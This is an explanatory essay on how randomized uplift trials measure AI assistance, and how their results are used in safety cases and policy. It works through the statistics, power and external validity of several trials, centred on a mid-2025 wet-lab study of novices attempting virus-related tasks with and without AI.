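# Using point-in-time AI uplift results in safety cases and policy

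## What uplift studies measure and which decisions use them

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, but let only one group use the AI system. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. AI developers run such studies on new models, often to learn whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Other researchers run them on programming, legal work, customer service and teaching, where high uplift is usually welcome.

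Suppose forty people who have never filled in a tax return volunteer for a study. Researchers randomly assign twenty to a room with a web browser and a chatbot, and the other twenty to a room with only a web browser. Everyone gets the same receipts, and an accountant who doesn't know who was in which room marks the returns. Fourteen people in the chatbot room (70%) file a correct return, compared with nine (45%) in the other, though with groups this small, luck could account for a good part of the gap. Random assignment matters because if people had picked their own room, those at ease with computers might have chosen the chatbot, and they might have done better even without it.

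The word "uplift" implies an improvement, but some studies find no gain or a loss, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. Organisations also use the word for different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the change from one model version to the next, with no human participants involved. A report on a small laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), calls the notion "not well defined". That seems a fair description of the word, but the quantity is clear enough once the people, the task and the comparison are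 specified.

### What the comparison group may use

The control condition is whatever the group without the AI system is allowed to use. In safety testing this is commonly basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, so researchers need to make some effort to keep AI out of this condition. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had their control group search through Google's "Web" tab to avoid these answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an eight-week study of 153 novices in a real laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked chatbots on both the participants' laptops and the network.

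What an uplift study measures depends on its control condition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used Reflection's own model, Beam, with novices who used Kimi K3, another company's model. This comparison is evidence about what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 is already available, but it does not directly measure what either model adds to a search engine. Reflection still concludes, from a small sample with one significant outlier, that neither model offers novices material uplift. That conclusion requires either a group without AI or an absolute standard for judging participants' plans.

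A baseline differs from a control condition, although the two terms are often confused. Paskov and colleagues use "baseline" only for the reference point against which people judge uplift across studies or over time. In the laboratory trial, the internet-only group was the control condition. One of the people who ran that trial later wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, that one benefit of the trial was settling a major disagreement about how much novices can do. If someone in 2027 compares a new result with the success rate of the 2025 internet-only group, they are using that rate as a baseline, and it may be a poor one by then even if it worked well as a control.

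The result also depends on how well the AI group uses the AI. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and practice, and novices often do it poorly. On a molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, the best model scored 49% on its own, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. METR notes that 40% of participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models work out why an experiment had gone wrong. An uplift study therefore measures the model and its users together, and the same model could produce a larger effect once people have learned to use it.

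### Percentage points and ratios

Suppose 2% of people finish a task without AI and 4% finish it with AI. The uplift can be correctly reported as two percentage points or as a doubling, and someone who wants to alarm an audience will choose the doubling. Neither figure determines the other. For example, a rise from 20% to 40% is also a doubling but adds 20 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 52% also adds two points but is a relative increase of only 4%.

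| Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2.0 | 20 |
| 40% | 42% | 2 points | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.02 points | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The difference in percentage points, together with a guess at how many people will try, is useful for estimating how many more will succeed. The ratio is more natural for scaling an existing estimate of the risk without AI.

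Real studies can also rank differently depending on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Zhang and colleagues report that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. At 13.5 points, that difference is slightly larger than the gain in the other study, but the ratio is only about 1.25.

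The headline result of Zhang and colleagues is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, although a rise from 5% to 17% is a factor of 3.4. The interval printed beside the 4.16, 2.63 to 6.87, belongs to an odds ratio, and the 4.16 is very probably one too. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 5% is 5 to 95 and 17% is 17 to 83. The second is about 3.9 times the first, close enough to 4.16 for rounding to explain the difference. An odds ratio nearly equals a ratio of rates when success is rare, but the two differ widely when success is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the rate by 1.6 and the odds by four.

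Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want the ratio to be the field's primary measure. They define it as

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means no effect. Their main argument is that a ratio has no units, so that one can compare studies which scored accuracy with studies which scored speed or quality. If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and U goes to infinity, and they treat this as a flag for a new capability that warrants the highest level of scrutiny.

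This reasoning holds for true rates but is less reliable for trial data. If a trial had fifty people in each group, with one success in the AI group and none in the control group, U would be infinite. If one control participant had also succeeded by chance, U would be 1. Ratios of marks have another problem, because a marking scheme has no natural zero. A score of 20 is double a score of 10, but if the examiner gives everyone ten extra marks for handing something in, the same work scores 30 and 20, which is only 1.5 times as many. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists the result of Anthropic's trial with its model Claude Opus 4 as 1.82 times, but this is a ratio of raw scores for written protocols, so it doesn't mean that 1.82 times as many people succeeded. A reader can calculate the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio from the two underlying figures and the number of people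 behind each, but can't recover those figures from the ratio alone.

### Why trials gained weight

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that evaluators put to the model alone. It is quick to repeat on every new model. For some years, low scores in biology gave some reassurance, because a model that scores well below human experts probably can't give a novice expert-level help. According to METR's account of the laboratory trial, companies could rely on benchmarks to help rule out risk only while models did worse than experts.

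AI models now outscore most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers things that go wrong in laboratory work with viruses. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the experts within their specialities. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped to build the test, dates the first model to pass the median expert to February 2024 in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The pattern extends beyond this test. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled between the models of late 2022 and those of April 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*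 reports that frontier models scored about 52% on a version of the virology test by mid-2026.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information, but that a harder set still distinguishes between models. Benchmarks no longer provide the reassurance they once did, and a high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a low score was of safety. This is because, as Hong and colleagues point out, written questions don't test hands-on skill or show whether a novice can get the right advice from a model and then act on it over weeks of work.

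Their own result shows how wide the gap can be. With models that had overtaken virologists on paper, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core laboratory sequence, against 6.6% of the internet group. That is four people against five, far too few to show that AI made no difference, but nobody would have guessed it from the benchmark scores. (Most domain experts and forecasters had not, METR reports.)

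### When a trial can be trusted, and for what

Random assignment makes a trial's results credible, but it supports fewer conclusions than people tend to assume. Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity, following a scheme from the social sciences.

A study has internal validity if AI access caused the difference it measured. Internal validity is weaker if control participants use a chatbot at home, or if the groups were not properly randomized. The second problem is a mild worry about the study by Zhang and colleagues. They randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to one condition each, but had another ten people alternate between AI and no AI in a fixed order.

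Construct validity is whether the task and its score measure the ability that the decision is about. In one long virology exercise in the same study, novices with AI did slightly worse than those without, 53% against 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that the exercise therefore tested reading about the right method rather than finding it. If so, the score would be of little use to someone worried about whether novices can find the method themselves.

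External validity is whether an effect found in a study holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. For example, if a study randomly assigns first-time filers to complete a tax return with or without a chatbot, even perfect randomization doesn't show how professional accountants would do with the same chatbot, or how first-time filers would do with a harder return.

### The decisions that rest on uplift results

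A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. An uplift result can serve as a premise in the argument for releasing a model. For example, the premise might be that novices with the model do no better at some dangerous task than novices with a search engine.

Developers also publish frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, summarizes what these frameworks require of an uplift study. The participants must be non-experts, the help must be good enough for reliable production and use of a weapon, the model must give expert-level instruction, and the uplift must be both statistically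 significant and large enough to matter. A small study will often miss significance even when the effect is real, so under a rule like this a model can count as below the threshold because the study was too small.

The third use of uplift studies is under laws and official codes. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which mandates evaluations of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require public reporting of safety evaluations. They describe these as rules about evaluation in general, and an uplift study is one kind of evidence that can go into such an evaluation. They also cite government documents that discuss uplift studies, including the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

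All of these decisions remain in effect after the study ends. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed researchers who run such trials, write that an uplift study estimates the effect of a specific model on a specific population and task at one point in time, and that people then use it to settle broader and longer-term questions about safeguards and deployment. The participants in the laboratory trial worked from late June to late August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. By METR's count, four frontier models launched during the trial. Anyone who used the result that spring was probably making a decision about a model that no participant had used, and about users with more months of practice than the participants had.

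The tax office has the same difficulty. Its forty volunteers can show it roughly how one chatbot affected first-time filers on one afternoon. But to decide whether to close its telephone helpline for the next three years, it needs to know how people will manage with chatbots that nobody has released yet.

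## What a single trial's estimate covers

The tax office's study can answer one narrow question, which is how much this chatbot changed the share of first-time filers who got this return right that afternoon, compared with filers who had only a web browser. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate the estimand. The number the study produces is an estimate of that quantity and is also affected by chance. A description of an uplift study's estimand needs to specify the model, the people, the task, the comparison, the outcome and the date. If one is missing, readers tend to assume whatever they were already worried about.

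For their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues drew on ICH E9(R1), a guideline that drug researchers use to define estimands. A drug trial's estimand can often omit the date, since a pill made next year will contain the same drug, but an AI trial's estimand needs one because the products and people's habits in using them change every few months.

### The six labels of the Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its main estimand looks like this:

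| Label | In the Active Site trial |
|---|---|
| Model | Free choice among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers |
| People | 153 adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience |
| Task | Three core tasks involved in making a virus, in an equipped laboratory, with minimal instructions |
| Comparison | The internet without AI, and nobody to ask for help |
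| Outcome | Difference in the share of people who completed all three tasks within eight weeks |
| Date | 26 June to 22 August 2025 |

The trial gives no estimate for any one model, so a developer can't use it as a figure for its own. Participants could switch between companies, and OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. More models also became available during the trial, including GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The estimate also describes models without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and that ordinary users may face.

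The "novices" in this trial also don't represent the general public. They had barely worked in a laboratory, but about four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. Those who took a reasoning test scored about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, although participants had to pick the right ones from a list that included irrelevant items. They did not have to buy anything, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the participants could have carried out a whole project of this kind by themselves.

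The estimate depends on how the analysis treats people who drop out. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis includes them, mostly as failures. In that analysis, the gain in success at growing cells fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The first analysis estimates the effect of offering AI to everyone who starts, and the second estimates the effect among people who keep coming. A determined attacker may have more in common with the second group. But attendance came after random assignment, so if AI stopped some struggling participants from giving up, the regular attenders with and without AI were no longer comparable.

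Within its stated scope, the trial was careful. The researchers registered their main outcome before participants started and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers later replaced their planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded, and lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They were still blind to the groups when they made both changes, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour a result.

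### What the researchers found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table shows this result and those for the individual tasks, including two (pipetting and measuring RNA) outside the core sequence.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
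| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The P value for the core sequence is 0.759, which is the probability that the AI group would do at least this well relative to the other group if AI made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, so a result that slightly favored the other group was bound to produce a high P value. The choice of test matters more for growing cells, where a two-sided test would have given a P value of about 0.1 instead of 0.059.

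AI access seemed to help people grow cells faster. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, with an interval of one to eleven days, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues found no such difference in how long people took to finish the core sequence.

They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task come in order. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so a few extra able or persistent people in one group can put it ahead at many steps at once.

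The ratio of about 1.4 that people often quote from the trial comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model pools all five tasks and accounts for differences in participants' ability. It estimates that AI access multiplies success on a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

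Both estimates point towards a benefit, although the AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, with a raw ratio of 0.79. The statistical model estimates a benefit there because it borrows information from the five single tasks, and the AI group did better on four of them. The core sequence itself contributes little information, since only nine participants in the whole trial finished it. Borrowing is a sensible way to use sparse data if AI helps about equally with different tasks, but there is some reason to doubt that it does. Judging from the chat logs, the AI models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

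### "No significant difference" and "no uplift"

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in their main outcome. Saying that AI made no difference would be a much stronger claim.

The tax study had only twenty people in each group, so its 25-point gap is not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +50 points. The study was too small to tell a useless chatbot from an excellent one.

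The interval for the laboratory trial can be worked out from its four counts. The rough method takes the standard error of the difference between two proportions:

SE = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

The 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −1.4 ± 7.5 percentage points, or roughly −9 to +6.

This approximation is poor when successes are rare, because it treats error as symmetrical, while a success rate near zero has much more room to be wrong upwards than downwards. Newcombe's method deals with this by first finding a range for each group separately. The range is 2.0% to 12.6% for the AI group and 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet group, and both stretch further above the observed rate than below it. The method then combines the distances from the observed rates to the ends of those ranges:

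Upper limit = −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) ≈ +6.9

Lower limit = −1.4 − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) ≈ −9.9

Hong and colleagues report these limits. If the true effect were at the upper limit and the internet group's true rate were 6.6%, AI would slightly more than double the completion rate, to 13.5%. Their interval for the ratio is wider still, from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI either doubling or halving a novice's chance of finishing.

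To argue that there is no worrying uplift, someone has to decide beforehand how much uplift would be worrying, and then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. This trial would have met a limit of ten percentage points but not a limit of a doubling, because doubling from 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. The same nine successes can therefore support or undermine a claim of safety, depending on a limit that doesn't come from the trial.

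The same mistake can occur with results reported later in a paper. Hong and colleagues report that participants who used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* states flatly that heavy users performed no better. But each standard deviation of additional use was associated with an estimated 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with heavy use helping a great deal. Even a clear link would have been hard to interpret, because participants weren't randomly assigned to use AI heavily.

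### How large an effect the trial could detect

Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually choose the power they want and then calculate how many people they need. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power and assumed, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With those figures, the standard formula gives about 75 people per group.

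Even on its own assumptions, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, of more than 20 percentage points. Then far fewer people finished than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

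With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed thirteen for the difference to be statistically significant. Twelve would have given a P value of 0.064. Thirteen successes out of 77 is a rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the internet group's.

Low completion makes the estimate less precise because the same ratio then involves so few people. Doubling a rate of 18.8% in a group of 77 produces about fourteen extra successes, but doubling a rate of 6.6% produces about five, and luck can easily add or remove five. In this trial, two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, likewise notes that with so few finishers, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

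Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people per group, by the same formula that gave 75. A trial that large would be hard to organise. The existing one cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for over a year (METR, 2026). Researchers could instead choose an outcome that more people reach, such as growing cells, which would make an effect easier to detect. But that outcome matters less, because a person who can only grow cells can't make a virus.

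### What forecasters expected

The trial did rule out some effects, including the one most forecasters had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

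| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall medians are 15 points apart, well above the interval's upper limit of +6.9, and the superforecasters' eight-point gap is just above it. The most useful thing about the main result is that its interval excludes both gaps, which the phrase "no significant difference" doesn't convey. The virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were the least accurate about how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is to begin.

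Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, thirty kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable, because the trial lasted only eight weeks and used a harmless virus, and a real outbreak depends on much more than novices' laboratory skills.

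### Reassurance or a reference point

One lesson people have drawn from the trial is that the current risk is lower than they had feared. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in the Hindustan Times article that the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, another senior author, warns in the same article against dismissing the fact that any novices succeeded. His warning is really about what novices can do without AI, since five of the nine who succeeded had none.

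The other lesson is that the trial provides a dated reference point. Active Site calls the trial a "snapshot" of mid-2025 that later results can be compared with. In METR's account, Righetti draws both lessons, writing that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat and will help them interpret a later trial that finds, for example, an uplift of 15 percentage points.

Which lesson someone prefers depends partly on why they think AI helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' chat logs, reports that some people thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing the work. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet. The result could stay reassuring for years if the first group is right, but it could stop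 being reassuring as soon as the next good model arrives if the second group is. We can't tell from the main result which group is right, because both explanations predict a small effect in the summer of 2025.

The trial supports the limited reassurance that, in the summer of 2025, access to the leading models did not give novices like these a very large advantage at tasks like these. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. Later writers may omit some of these details, though some keep most of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of governance options, describes the trial in one sentence that mentions the 153 participants, the mid-2025 models, the novices and the modest gains at intermediate stages. It gives no uncertainty interval, so a reader can't tell whether "did not significantly improve" reflects a precise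 estimate near zero or an imprecise one.

Even with this trial as a reference point, a later trial still needs its own internet group, because the internet group's 6.6% is uncertain, with a range of 2.8% to 14.5%. If a trial in 2027 gave AI to everyone and 14% finished, that would be about twice 6.6%, but the true rate without AI could have been close to 14% all along.

A follow-up trial would also need to be larger. Active Site has scheduled one for later in 2026. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat of the trial with newer models would find. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant, which suggests that the forecasters anchored heavily on a single noisy result. If the median forecasts are right and the internet group stays at 6.6%, a repeat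 of the same size would almost certainly find no significant difference in 2026, and in 2030 it would still fail to detect the effect about three times out of four.

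## Applying a result to other people, tasks and settings

The tax office's forty volunteers were first-time filers with a free afternoon. The office wants to know about everyone who phones its helpline, including shopkeepers, pensioners and people with disorganised records. Randomly assigning the volunteers to two rooms can't make them resemble those callers.

This is a problem of external validity. Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley divided it into four headings in 1963, and the textbook that Campbell later wrote with William Shadish and Thomas Cook keeps them. For the tax study they look like this:

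| What can differ | In the study | In the decision |
|---|---|---|
| People | First-time filers who volunteered | Everyone who phones the helpline |
| Treatment | One chatbot, which the office chose | Whatever chatbot people already use |
| Outcome | One correct return | Correct returns year after year |
| Setting | A quiet room with every receipt supplied | A kitchen table with some receipts missing |

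A study's result may apply to other people but not to other tasks or settings, so calling the study "externally valid" means little without specifying which people, tasks and settings it is meant to apply to. The date is part of the setting, and with AI, a result that is sound in every other respect may not hold at a later date.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a trial shows only that something worked where it was tested, and that people need further premises to conclude that it will work elsewhere. One premise is that the new place has the supporting factors, which are the other things a cause needs to have its effect, as a match needs oxygen to light.

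The tax office gave everyone in the study a complete set of receipts. At home, people may file incorrect returns mainly because they are missing paperwork, and a chatbot can't fix that by explaining deductions well. It could be as good as it was in the study and still help very few people.

If every participant has all their receipts, even a larger study wouldn't show whether receipts matter. The office has to work that out from what it knows about how the chatbot helps and why people make mistakes.

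The target setting can also have supporting factors that the trial lacked. Participants in the laboratory trial had nobody to ask, whereas someone outside it might have a friend who once worked in a laboratory. Such a friend might make AI more useful by spotting its mistakes, or less useful by making it unnecessary. The trial also supplied equipment and materials, so it couldn't measure any help that AI might give with obtaining them.

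Cartwright developed part of this critique with the economist Angus Deaton. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, divides their argument into two parts. First, chance differences between the groups can put a single trial's result far from the true average effect. Second, the trial may differ from the setting where people want to apply its result. Adding participants helps only with the first problem.

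### Reweighting by the target's mix

Sometimes the trial and the target contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. The calculation is then fairly easy.

Suppose the tax office runs a bigger study with 1,000 filers and tests their skill at using AI before assigning them to a room. Of these filers, 800 have low skill and 200 have high skill. Most of the people who will use the chatbot next year have high skill.

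| | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI skill | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| High AI skill | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Everyone in the study (80% low-skill) | 44% | 46% | 2 points |
| Everyone in the target (80% high-skill) | 56% | 64% | 8 points |

The study's headline would be an uplift of two points, which is correct for the people who took part. To get the figure for the target, the office takes the effect within each subgroup and weights it by that subgroup's share of the target:

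Uplift in target = Σ (uplift in subgroup z) × (share of subgroup z in target)

= (0 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.8) = 8 points

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this a transport formula. They define transportability as a licence to carry an effect from an experiment into a population where researchers can only observe. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment in each age group, and someone wants the effect in New York, where people are older. Their formula is

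P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, x is the treatment and z is the age group. do(x) means that the researchers set the treatment themselves, as in a trial, rather than observing who chose it. The star marks quantities for New York. The formula averages the treatment's outcomes across the Los Angeles age groups, weighting each group by its share of New York's population.

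The formula gives a success rate, so the tax office would apply it once with the chatbot (64%) and once without (56%), and then subtract. Someone who prefers a ratio would also calculate the two rates first and then divide, because averaging the subgroups' ratios gives 1.13 here instead of the true 1.14. The gap can be much larger when the subgroups start from very different rates.

Reweighting gives the office a more relevant estimate, but also a less precise one. The new estimate depends mostly on high-skill filers, and the office has data on only 200 of them. The 95% interval is about 2 ± 6 points for the study's own result and about 8 ± 11 points for the target.

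### When the calculation is allowed

The calculation requires that the subgroups capture every difference between the trial and the target that changes the size of the effect, and that the trial included every subgroup in the target.

People often break the first requirement by sorting participants on a trait that is only correlated with what determines the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a Los Angeles study that recorded language proficiency but not age. Suppose age determines how people respond to the treatment, and proficiency only tends to rise with age. If New Yorkers are more proficient because they are older, the effect there may well differ. If they are the same age and just learned the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would make it less accurate. The proficiency scores look the same in both cases, so researchers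 can't tell from them which case is true.

Uplift studies could easily have this problem with AI skill if they measure it by how many hours a week someone uses a chatbot. The heavy users in a trial might be programmers who check everything the model tells them, while heavy users in the target population might mostly chat to it in the evenings. These two groups would gain different amounts from AI, so reweighting by hours of use would give the wrong answer.

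The tax office also has to measure people's skill with chatbots before the study starts. People who spend an afternoon with a chatbot get better at using it, so a test at the end would partly measure the effect of access. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a variable lying between the treatment and the outcome needs a different formula.

They also have a good explanation for why researchers seldom state such requirements. Researchers look prudent when they list threats to their conclusions, but stating an assumption invites people to attack it, so they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A warning that "our sample may not be representative" is hard to disagree with but of little use to someone making a decision. It's much more useful to write that "we assume that only people with more laboratory experience would gain more than our participants did, and that few of the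 people we worry about have it", because a biosecurity expert can argue with that.

The formula is mainly useful for adjusting for differences between people, because a trial usually includes several kinds of people but rarely more than one kind of setting. If the tax office had run its study in ten towns, it could have compared the results from rural and urban towns and reweighted them to represent the whole country. It used one building, so it can only assume that the building made no difference.

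### Volunteers in place of attackers

When a developer runs an uplift study on weapons, the target population is people who want to cause harm. No ethics board would let researchers recruit them, and they would be unlikely to identify themselves. The trial therefore has no known participants from the subgroup that the decision is about, and reweighting the participants it does have can't correct for that. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap between the trial and the target population. The problem also occurs outside AI, and *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) cites a study of it in Ugandan cash transfer programs.

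Researchers use volunteers as proxies for the people of concern. The volunteers resemble those people in some ways, usually in how little they know about biology. Proxies can show what someone with that knowledge is able to do, since growing cells takes the same skill whatever a person plans to do with them. If many volunteers succeed with AI, then people with similar skills and bad intentions could probably succeed in similar conditions. Failure is less informative, because a volunteer on an hourly wage may give up where someone determined to cause harm would keep going.

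A trial with ordinary volunteers can't show whether AI would help determined people more or less than it helped the volunteers, so its result isn't a lower limit on determined people's uplift. Determination also helps people who don't have AI. Suppose 10% of volunteers finish a task without AI and 20% finish it with AI, an uplift of ten percentage points. If 30% of determined people finish without AI and 35% finish with it, their uplift is only five points, although they succeed more often than the volunteers both with and without AI. Determined people's uplift could also be larger than the volunteers', if people without AI get stuck at a point where more effort doesn't help, while people with AI can keep asking questions until they get past it.

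Researchers can partly test whether an uplift result applies to other people and settings by changing the study's conditions and participants. They could pay some participants a large bonus for finishing, give others twice as long, and recruit people with different amounts of AI practice. If uplift grew with the size of the bonus, they would have reason to expect more of it among people with stronger motives. That would still be extrapolation, but better than assuming that motive has no effect.

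The tasks are also proxies. Vaccaro and colleagues propose choosing them by similarity, which involves scoring many tasks on a common set of features and then checking whether performance on the safe proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data, so the proxy must explain more than a quarter of the variation in the other task's results. This check is sensible, but the threshold is low because it can leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. The check also covers only other safe tasks. Nobody can collect results on the dangerous task, so researchers still have to assume that the proxy predicts performance on it.

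### A trial on written and computer-based biology

The trial by Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, is a useful test of these ideas because it covered many tasks and compared participants with experts and with models working alone. It used eight sets of biology tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

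The overall odds ratio of 4.16 is strong evidence that AI helped these people with these tasks. The AI group was ahead on seven of the eight sets, so AI would probably also help similar people on another written biology test. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size, which varied widely here. On one coding task the average score was 17% without AI and 78% with it, while on the long virology exercise the AI group did slightly worse. The overall odds ratio therefore depends on which tests the researchers picked.

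The participants are harder to generalize from. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film answered the 206 written questions, which made up six of the eight sets. Only one or two people worked on each question. More questions would give a better estimate of how AI affects those ten people, but wouldn't make them more representative of novices. Most of the ten were hourly staff who worked in person, and some participants in the study had evaluated language models or written prompts for them before. In the terms of the tax example, the study may have had more high-skill users than a random group of novices would.

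The table shows how novices with AI compared with other groups. All figures are average scores.

| Test | Novices with AI | Comparison group | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI | 5.1% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Experts without AI | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without AI | 10.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Experts without AI | 31.0% |
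| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts without AI | 32.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Best model alone | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best model alone | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone | 21.1% |

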